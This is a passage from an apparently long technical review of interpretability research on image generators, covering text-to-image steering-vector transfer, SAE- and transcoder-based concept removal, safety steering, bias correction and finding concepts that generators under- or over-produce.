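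Emotion transferred best overall. Its transfer into text averaged 0.95, but ranged from 0.48 in Liquid's early layers to 1.59 in Emu3.5's late layers.

Left and right hardly transferred, but the native vectors were mostly poor too, so this is weak evidence on whether text and images share the concept. The result is more useful as an accidental negative control, because the main comparison has no random vectors. A vector that changed pictures in meaningless ways could in principle score up to 0.5, since the judge would be right half the time by luck. The near-zero scores for left and right suggest that the judge usually calls a tie when the property hasn't changed. Random vectors would still have been worth including, because mood and clutter may change by accident more often than position does.

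Size transferred from text to images but poorly from images to text, possibly because the edits for size, like those for depth, also changed how much of the frame the object filled. The image-derived size vector might then lead the model to write about things being close rather than large. Asking the judge about distance in the texts steered for size would be an easy way to check this guess.

### Recoveries above 1

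In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text-derived vectors often steered pictures better than image-derived ones, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. These recoveries are probably high because the image-derived vectors they are measured against steered weakly, not because text represents age better than pictures do. At the middle layers, the area for image-derived vectors on pictures was 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying these areas by the average recoveries at those layers gives roughly 0.55 for text-derived vectors in both Emu3.5 and Liquid, and 0.70 in UniAR. So text-derived vectors seem to have steered UniAR's pictures best, even though its recovery was the lowest.

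Some of the image-derived vectors were also unstable. Zeng and colleagues split the picture pairs into random halves and computed a vector from each half. For emotion and position in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the two halves' vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.45 to 0.84, compared with at least 0.91 for every other vector. Averaging over image tokens may be part of the cause, since a smile occupies few of them. Averaging also caused problems in video, where the averaged directions could be used to detect which way a ball was rolling but not to change it.

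A second measure supports this reading. The team edited each unsteered picture in two opposite ways, such as happier and sadder, and scored how close the steered picture came to each version, from 0 to 100. UniAR's pictures shifted most. The other two models' scores were only a few points from the neutral 50, so the judge's favorable ratings often reflected small changes.

For someone who just wants to steer Emu3.5 or Liquid, the practical lesson is simple enough: get the vector from text.

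### Formal clothes and blurry prose

Emotion and age can appear in both text and images. In UniAR, the same team also tested concepts that seem to belong to only one of the two.

The formality vector came from pairs of sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". In messages to a friend, it cut contractions from 49 to 0 over 20 prompts. Adding it to image tokens put people in suits, stacked laundry neatly and turned a menu into plain typeset print, though none of the prompts mentioned clothing or formality. Steering in the colloquial direction made scenes warmer and more cluttered.

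Steering with a vector for French as opposed to English gave houses mansard roofs and filled posters with French-looking words that don't exist. When the prompt set a scene in East Asia, the scene stayed there. The vector also had the unintended effect of making people look more feminine.

In the other direction, the team reduced pictures to 48 × 48 pixels and used the difference from the originals as a steering vector. Steering text towards low resolution made it short and vague. A description of a view from a window shrank from 65 words to 36, called the view "blurry" and expressed uncertainty about what the narrator was doing. With other vectors of the same size, including random ones, answers were 57 to 73 words long, so the shortening wasn't just an effect of adding any vector of that size.

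The camera height direction steered images cleanly but barely transferred to text. Its only effect on text was to shift the odds between "above" and "below" when the model completed a sentence about where the shot was taken from, and it never changed the most likely next word.

I would be careful about inferring from these examples which concepts the vectors represent. Formal English often appears alongside offices and suits, so a vector computed from formal sentences may represent formal occasions as well as formal wording. The text outputs also hint at this, because at high strength the formality vector changed the content of the model's writing as well as its style. An apology for a noisy party, for example, came to deny that the noise was the writer's fault. Steering images can therefore reveal what else a text direction represents, which would be hard to notice from emails alone.

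### Far apart, partly parallel

A happy sentence and a happy picture could give similar vectors in two ways. Their activations could be close together, or text and pictures could occupy separate regions that are laid out alike, so that the step from sad to happy points the same way in both.

A small example shows how the second can happen. Let the first number record whether a token is text or image:

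| | Sad | Happy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Picture | (−10, 0, 0) | (−10, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The vector for the happy picture is 1.4 units from the vector for the sad picture and 20 units from the vector for the happy sentence. Yet the difference between the happy and sad pictures has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the difference between the happy and sad sentences. This is because subtraction cancels the first coordinate, which is the same for both pictures and the same for both sentences.

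UniAR shows this pattern for some concepts. In its middle layers, the average happy picture is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as it is from the average sad picture. The smallest such ratio is 7, for depth. The text and image vectors nevertheless have a cosine similarity of 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion, 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos. Two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero.

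For size and depth, the text-derived and image-derived vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about zero. Even so, the text-derived depth vector recovered 85% of the native vector's effect on pictures, and the image-derived one recovered 96% on text. In Emu3.5, nearly all the vectors are close to perpendicular, and text-derived ones still steer pictures. A transferred vector can therefore work without pointing the same way as the native one, much like the two nearly unrelated "smile" directions in ordinary image generators. Successful transfer shows that image tokens respond suitably to the text-derived vector, but not that the model has a single direction for the concept.

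Across the three models, alignment predicted recovery only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was strongest for text-derived vectors applied to images in UniAR (0.76), but slightly negative for the same transfer in Emu3.5 and Liquid. In those two models, it was positive only for transfer into text (0.47 and 0.69). These values fell to 0.04 and 0.35 when the team used the transferred vector's own area instead of recovery, so much of the positive correlation may come from differences in how well the native vectors worked. Each correlation rests on only seven concepts at three depths.

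Averaging the two vectors for a concept did not clearly improve results. On text, the best mixture had an area of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the text-derived vector alone. If both vectors were the same underlying direction plus unrelated errors, averaging should have cancelled some of the errors and helped more.

These experiments only add vectors. Removing the text-derived direction from the image tokens of a happy chef would test whether UniAR uses that direction in ordinary generation.

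### Evidence for separation

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found that text and image activations are mostly separate in models trained from scratch to generate both text and images. The activations were further apart than in models that were adapted from language models or could write only text. When the models trained from scratch answered questions about a picture, the visual information tended to reach the text through a single token placed after the image.

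This fits the geometry in UniAR, where the two regions are also far apart. It doesn't rule out steering, because adding an image-derived vector directly to the text tokens bypasses the single token that matters when a model writes about an image.

According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) found that multimodal language models often use disjoint circuits for the same task in text and in images. A direction found in text could still work on images, because two circuits with no components in common can respond to similar directions in the residual stream. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues) found that vectors from a text-only language model improved the visual understanding of the multimodal model built on it. Both studies concern understanding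 images, which may work differently from generating them.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* that look harder to reconcile with shared directions. They edited the weights of three models so that each would complete a sentence with a new fact, such as that apples are blue. They then asked for a picture without mentioning the colour, and a vision-language model checked whether the new fact was visible. The highest success rate in pictures was 18.5%, for BLIP3o-4B, compared with 76.3% in text for the same edits. In OmniGen2, 91.9% of edits to relational facts, such as somebody's occupation, worked in text, but only 13.2% showed up in pictures.

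However, these models are unified in a looser sense. A language model processes the prompt and passes its activations to a separate diffusion transformer, which draws the image. The edits changed only the language model, so they could affect the image only through those activations. In the third model, Ovis-U1, a fixed projection compresses the activations before they reach the diffusion transformer, and an edit only slightly changed what the transformer received. When Ovis-U1 wrote out the relevant fact before drawing, the success rate of the same edits on pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3%. In BLIP3o-4B, this step hardly helped (18.5% to 19.3%). Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about unified models in general, attributing their inconsistencies to poor alignment between the maps into and out of the shared space rather than to the lack of such a space.

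The test for text was also much easier than the one for pictures. An edit counted as a success in text if the model got the first token of the new answer right in the same sentence used for the edit. When the sentence instead put the object in a realistic scene, success in text fell by roughly 70%. A good part of the apparent gap between text and pictures therefore exists because the edits don't generalise well, even to other sentences. Some facts, like who created something, are also hard to see in any picture.

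A model edited to store the fact that apples are blue has to recall it when drawing an apple, despite what it had already learned about apples. Steering with a vector requires no recall because it pushes every image token towards blue. An edited model could therefore still draw a red apple, even if it has a good direction for blue shared between text and images.

Wang and Li (2026) also transferred steering vectors but got a conflicting result. According to Zeng and colleagues, they found that text-derived vectors steer images well but image-derived vectors steer text poorly. Their main model was ByteDance Seed's BAGEL, which has 14 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active at a time, and largely separate weights for generating text and images. The separate weights could explain some of the poor transfer, but not all of it, because Wang and Li also saw only limited transfer in autoregressive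 models.

They computed even their image vectors from contrasting text inputs, whereas Zeng's team used edited pictures, which can isolate a visual difference better. They also measured the effect differently, by looking at short answers to questions. A push that makes a story gloomier may well leave a one-word answer unchanged, as the camera-height vector did.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In the early and middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, image-derived vectors recovered only 37% to 59% of the native effect on text, much the same asymmetry that Wang and Li report. Recovery rose to about 90% only in the late layers, and that figure includes values such as 181% for colour in Emu3.5, which suggests that the native vector may have been weak.

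UniAR is the only one of the three models with good transfer in both directions across most of its layers. Its language-aligned image encoder may be the reason, but UniAR differs from the other two models in too many ways to be sure. The team had also tried several models before UniAR, including BAGEL, and chose UniAR partly because it gave encouraging results for concepts such as depth, which hadn't worked at all in earlier models.

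## Removing concepts, correcting bias and finding gaps

Most experiments described so far add something to a picture. Removing a concept is a harder test of how well researchers understand a direction, because the concept has to disappear no matter what the prompt is, while everything else stays the same. *CASteer* and *SHIFT* attempt this with mean differences, and *EraseSAE* does it in video. The methods below mostly look for the concept in a dictionary. Similar tools can change how often a generator draws men or women, or show what it leaves out.

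### Removing styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by suppressing a few SAE features. They use a version fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. The method has five steps:

1. Switch off the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time, and pick the block that matters most for styles and the one that matters most for objects.
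2. Train an SAE with 20,480 features on each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps.
3. Score every feature for the concept at every step, as Surkov and colleagues did for the pig and the bunny (a feature's share of the total activation with the concept, minus its share without it), but using averages over many prompts.
4. Keep only the features with the very highest scores. This leaves one feature per step for a style and about two for an object.
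5. During generation, wherever a chosen feature's activation s is above its usual average, replace it with γ·m·s. Here m is the feature's average on prompts with the concept, and γ is a negative number.

Suppose s = 3, m = 2 and γ = −1. The new activation is −6, so the edit adds −9 times the feature's decoder direction. The paper describes γ as normalised by m, but its formula multiplies by m. Cywiński and Deja use γ = −1 for every style. For objects, they tune γ separately and get values from −1 to −30.

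The table compares SAeUron with SalUn and ESD, which retrain the model, and UCE, which edits the model's weights with a formula. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the target. The other columns show how often the classifier still recognises everything else.

| | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
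|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron is clearly the best at removing styles. For objects, SalUn removes slightly more than SAeUron and does much less damage. The "removed" columns overstate every method's success because they count a ruined picture as a removal. When nothing takes the removed object's place, the classifier's output is largely random.

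In a second test, adding the style features during generation from an empty prompt produced pictures that looked like the corresponding style. But the method depends on the SAE's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half the styles, it removed 99.8% of those and 51.0% of the rest.

### One feature for each concept

An ordinary SAE may spread a concept over several features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) therefore continues training an existing SAE with labels. It assigns each concept its highest-scoring feature and adds a penalty of −log σ(v) whenever the prompt names the concept. The variable v is the feature's value before the SAE picks its top features, and the sigmoid function σ maps v to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls from 0.69 at v = 0 to 0.05 at v = 3, so training pushes the feature to be active.

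This made object removal more effective and less damaging. SAEmnesia removed 94.7% of objects and kept 91.4% of other objects and 88.5% of styles. In the team's rerun, SAeUron scored 87.2%, 85.6% and 74.1% on the same measures. The new features also needed weaker steering, with an average γ of −6.6 instead of −21.3. But damage still builds up as more objects are removed. After the team removed nine together, the classifier recognised the remaining content only 60.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron.

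The labels change the dictionary but not the generator, so a single feature for cats doesn't show that the generator has a single direction for cats. In SAeUron, cats and dogs shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps, and they still did in the main version of SAEmnesia. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) argues that one feature per concept is too restrictive when a concept's finer details are spread over several features.

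The method also transferred poorly to SDXL Turbo, where it removed 63.6% of target objects but kept only 45.2% of the others. These scores average 54.4%, compared with 50% for an unmodified model. Cassano and colleagues attribute part of the poor transfer to the classifiers, which were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

### Removing the concept from the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, work on the text encoder instead. They run a prompt such as "naked, nude, bare" through an SAE and add the decoded result to the user's prompt:

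x′ = x + λ(s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …)

where x is the user's text vectors and s_i is the activation of feature i on the concept prompt. With λ = −0.5, this subtracts half of everything the SAE finds in the concept prompt. Since the method uses all the active features and doesn't select any, subtracting half of the concept prompt's own text vectors might work nearly as well. The main comparison has no such baseline.

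On the benchmark that *CASteer* and *SHIFT* also used, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team trained the SAE on the benchmark's prompts and also used them to compare layers, dictionary sizes and strengths. The evidence on quality is better. In a study with 22 people and 50 harmless pictures, 44.7% of choices favoured the steered version and 44.9% the original.

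*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts at the small layer that converts the text encoder's output as it enters the image network. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and the autoregressive model Infinity all have such a layer. The team replaces it with a transcoder trained to imitate the original. To remove "Van Gogh", they find the 32 features active on each token of the name and change their decoder directions so that together they produce the output for an empty token.

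Suppose one of these features has activation 4, and the method pairs it with a feature that has activation 2 on the empty token and direction d. The method replaces the first feature's direction with (2/4)·d = 0.5d, so that feature now contributes 4·0.5d = 2d, the same as the empty token's feature. The method edits every feature active on the name, including any that Van Gogh shares with other painters.

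The team used the vision-language model LLaVA to check whether a style was gone. But LLaVA often failed to recognise the style even in unedited pictures, and these failures would count as removals. The first column below gives the share of unedited pictures in which LLaVA missed the style. LOCOEDIT is another method that edits weights.

| Style removed | No edit | LOCOEDIT | UCE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
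| SD3.5 Large | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 85.4% |

On FLUX, the two older methods did no better than leaving the model unedited, while the transcoder's 88.6% is an improvement of about 20 points. LLaVA recognised about 95% of objects in unedited pictures, so objects don't have this problem. The transcoder removed 93.2% of objects on FLUX but only 68.0% on SD3.5, where UCE removed 84.5%.

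Nudity detections on FLUX.1-dev fell from 605 to 153. *SHIFT* did just as well with plain mean differences, so the dictionary had no obvious advantage for this concept.

### From one kind of harm to another

A dictionary that represents harmful content in general should also work on kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, test a weaker version of this with their SafeDIG method. They train SAEs on the differences in activations between safe and harmful prompts from six categories, such as violence and hate. They keep the encoder and retrain only the decoder on a few examples of a seventh category, sexual content. During generation, the method either blends the activation with its reconstruction or pushes it away from the features linked to harm.

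Without steering, 24.7% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures across all seven categories were unsafe. The table shows the unsafe share with an SAE at each of three places.

| Place | SAE from six categories | After retraining the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Double-stream blocks | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Single-stream blocks | 21.8% | 24.4% |

The team concludes that the double-stream blocks hold the most reusable safety features. But steering there barely helped before the decoder was retrained, so the result depends on the retraining as well as the choice of blocks.

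The full method also ranks combinations of place and operation before training. It reduced the share of unsafe pictures to 11.5% on FLUX and from 45.7% to 25.7% on SD3.5 Large. Xue and colleagues describe the safe-minus-harmful difference as an empirical signal, not an isolated safety direction.

They also adapted SAeUron to both models, with mixed results. On SD3.5, it reduced unsafe pictures to 39.6%, but the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries rose from 77.8% to 84.1%.

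### Why a missing concept may still be there

None of these methods erases what the image network learned about drawing the concept. SAeUron and SAEmnesia suppress features while the model runs, and Cassano and colleagues note that detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. The transcoder is a permanent part of the edited model, but it only changes how the text enters the image network, so the layers that can paint like Van Gogh remain.

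The concept may also remain in the activations. When Ding removed the viewing plane from one block of PixArt-α, later blocks recovered some of the information about the angle. An image classifier would miss this kind of recovery if the signal were too weak to affect the picture.

A hypothetical model illustrates what we can and can't learn by removing a direction. It draws a dog whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a is the amount of our "dog" direction and b is other evidence for a dog.

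| | a | b | Total | Dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, unchanged | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Prompt 1, direction removed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Prompt 2, unchanged | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Prompt 2, direction removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Prompt 2, direction reversed | −5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | No |

The direction is necessary for prompt 1, although b still contains information about the dog after the direction is removed. It isn't necessary for prompt 2, but strongly reversing it still makes the dog disappear. SAeUron also reverses features, so its success doesn't show that those features were necessary.

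Researchers have recovered erased concepts from models treated with a range of removal methods. If a concept returns while its direction is fully suppressed, the model can generate it without that direction, so the original removal shows at most that the direction was necessary for the tested prompts. With SAeUron, some of the concept may instead remain because the method leaves weak activations unchanged.

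### Changing the proportions

Correcting bias requires changing how often something appears without removing it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for SAE features that affect gender, race and age. They work with a text-to-image model and a model that takes no prompt, whose bias therefore can't be corrected by rewording one.

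To choose features, they train a small classifier that estimates an attribute, such as the probability that a face is male. They then raise the features gradually from a baseline to their actual values, and record how sensitive the classifier is to each one along the way:

score of feature i = (s_i − baseline) × (average gradient with respect to s_i)

If a feature rises from 0 to 2 and the average gradient is 0.1, the feature's score is 0.2, which is its contribution to the predicted probability. The method sums these scores over many pictures, selects the highest-scoring features, and multiplies their activations by a constant or adds a constant to them.

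Unlike SAeUron's score, this one measures an effect, though only on the classifier's estimate. Only the later intervention tests the effect on the picture. Shi and colleagues report that this intervention let them control the proportions while preserving image quality, as *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* did by adding vectors to attention heads.

An edit can be poor even when the resulting proportions look balanced. Shi and colleagues found that different gender features control different details, such as hairstyle. Suppose a generator draws 80 men and 20 women for every 100 doctors. Lengthening the hair in 30 of the men's portraits might lead a classifier to label them as women and report a 50-50 split, even though only the hair has changed. People should therefore judge the portraits too, and check that age, race and clothing haven't shifted along with gender.

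### Finding what a generator leaves out

Dictionaries can also help find concepts that a generator produces too often or too rarely. For *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used to train all four models they studied. Each model generated an image from every caption. The team ran the real and generated images through DINOv2, a vision model, and an SAE with 32,000 features trained on its activations. They required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, to keep the features stable between training runs.

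For each feature, they calculated

δ = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real ones)

A δ of 0.5 means no difference. The team calls a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. For example, if a concept averages 0.5 in generated pictures and 3 in real ones, then δ = σ(−2.5) = 0.08, so the concept is suppressed.

As written, this formula would miss rare concepts. If a feature has activation 10 in one real picture out of 100, its average is 0.1, and a model that never draws the concept gets δ = 0.48. The study's examples include concepts as rare as bird feeders, so the actual calculation may have averaged over fewer pictures.

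| | Examples |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | Bird feeders, DVD discs, white space on documents |
| Suppressed only in Kandinsky | Pans |
| Exaggerated | Wooden backgrounds, palm trees, dark shadows under animals |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values. Stable Diffusion 1.5's correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46. Some gaps therefore seem to depend on the model and not just on the data. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show larger differences, which fits the idea that models learn rare concepts poorly. These larger differences could also be partly noise, since an average over a few pictures is less reliable.

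A small difference isn't always a good sign either. Some generated pictures closely matched the originals, apparently because the model had memorised a template, such as the outline of a garment.

This SAE is applied only to finished pictures, so it can show that a concept is missing but not why. Captions from the web are often vague, and the model may never have been clearly prompted for a bird feeder. Researchers could first prompt for one directly. If that fails, they could look for a bird-feeder feature in the generator's own activations and amplify it. If a bird feeder then appeared, that would suggest the model can draw one but ordinary prompts don't trigger this ability.
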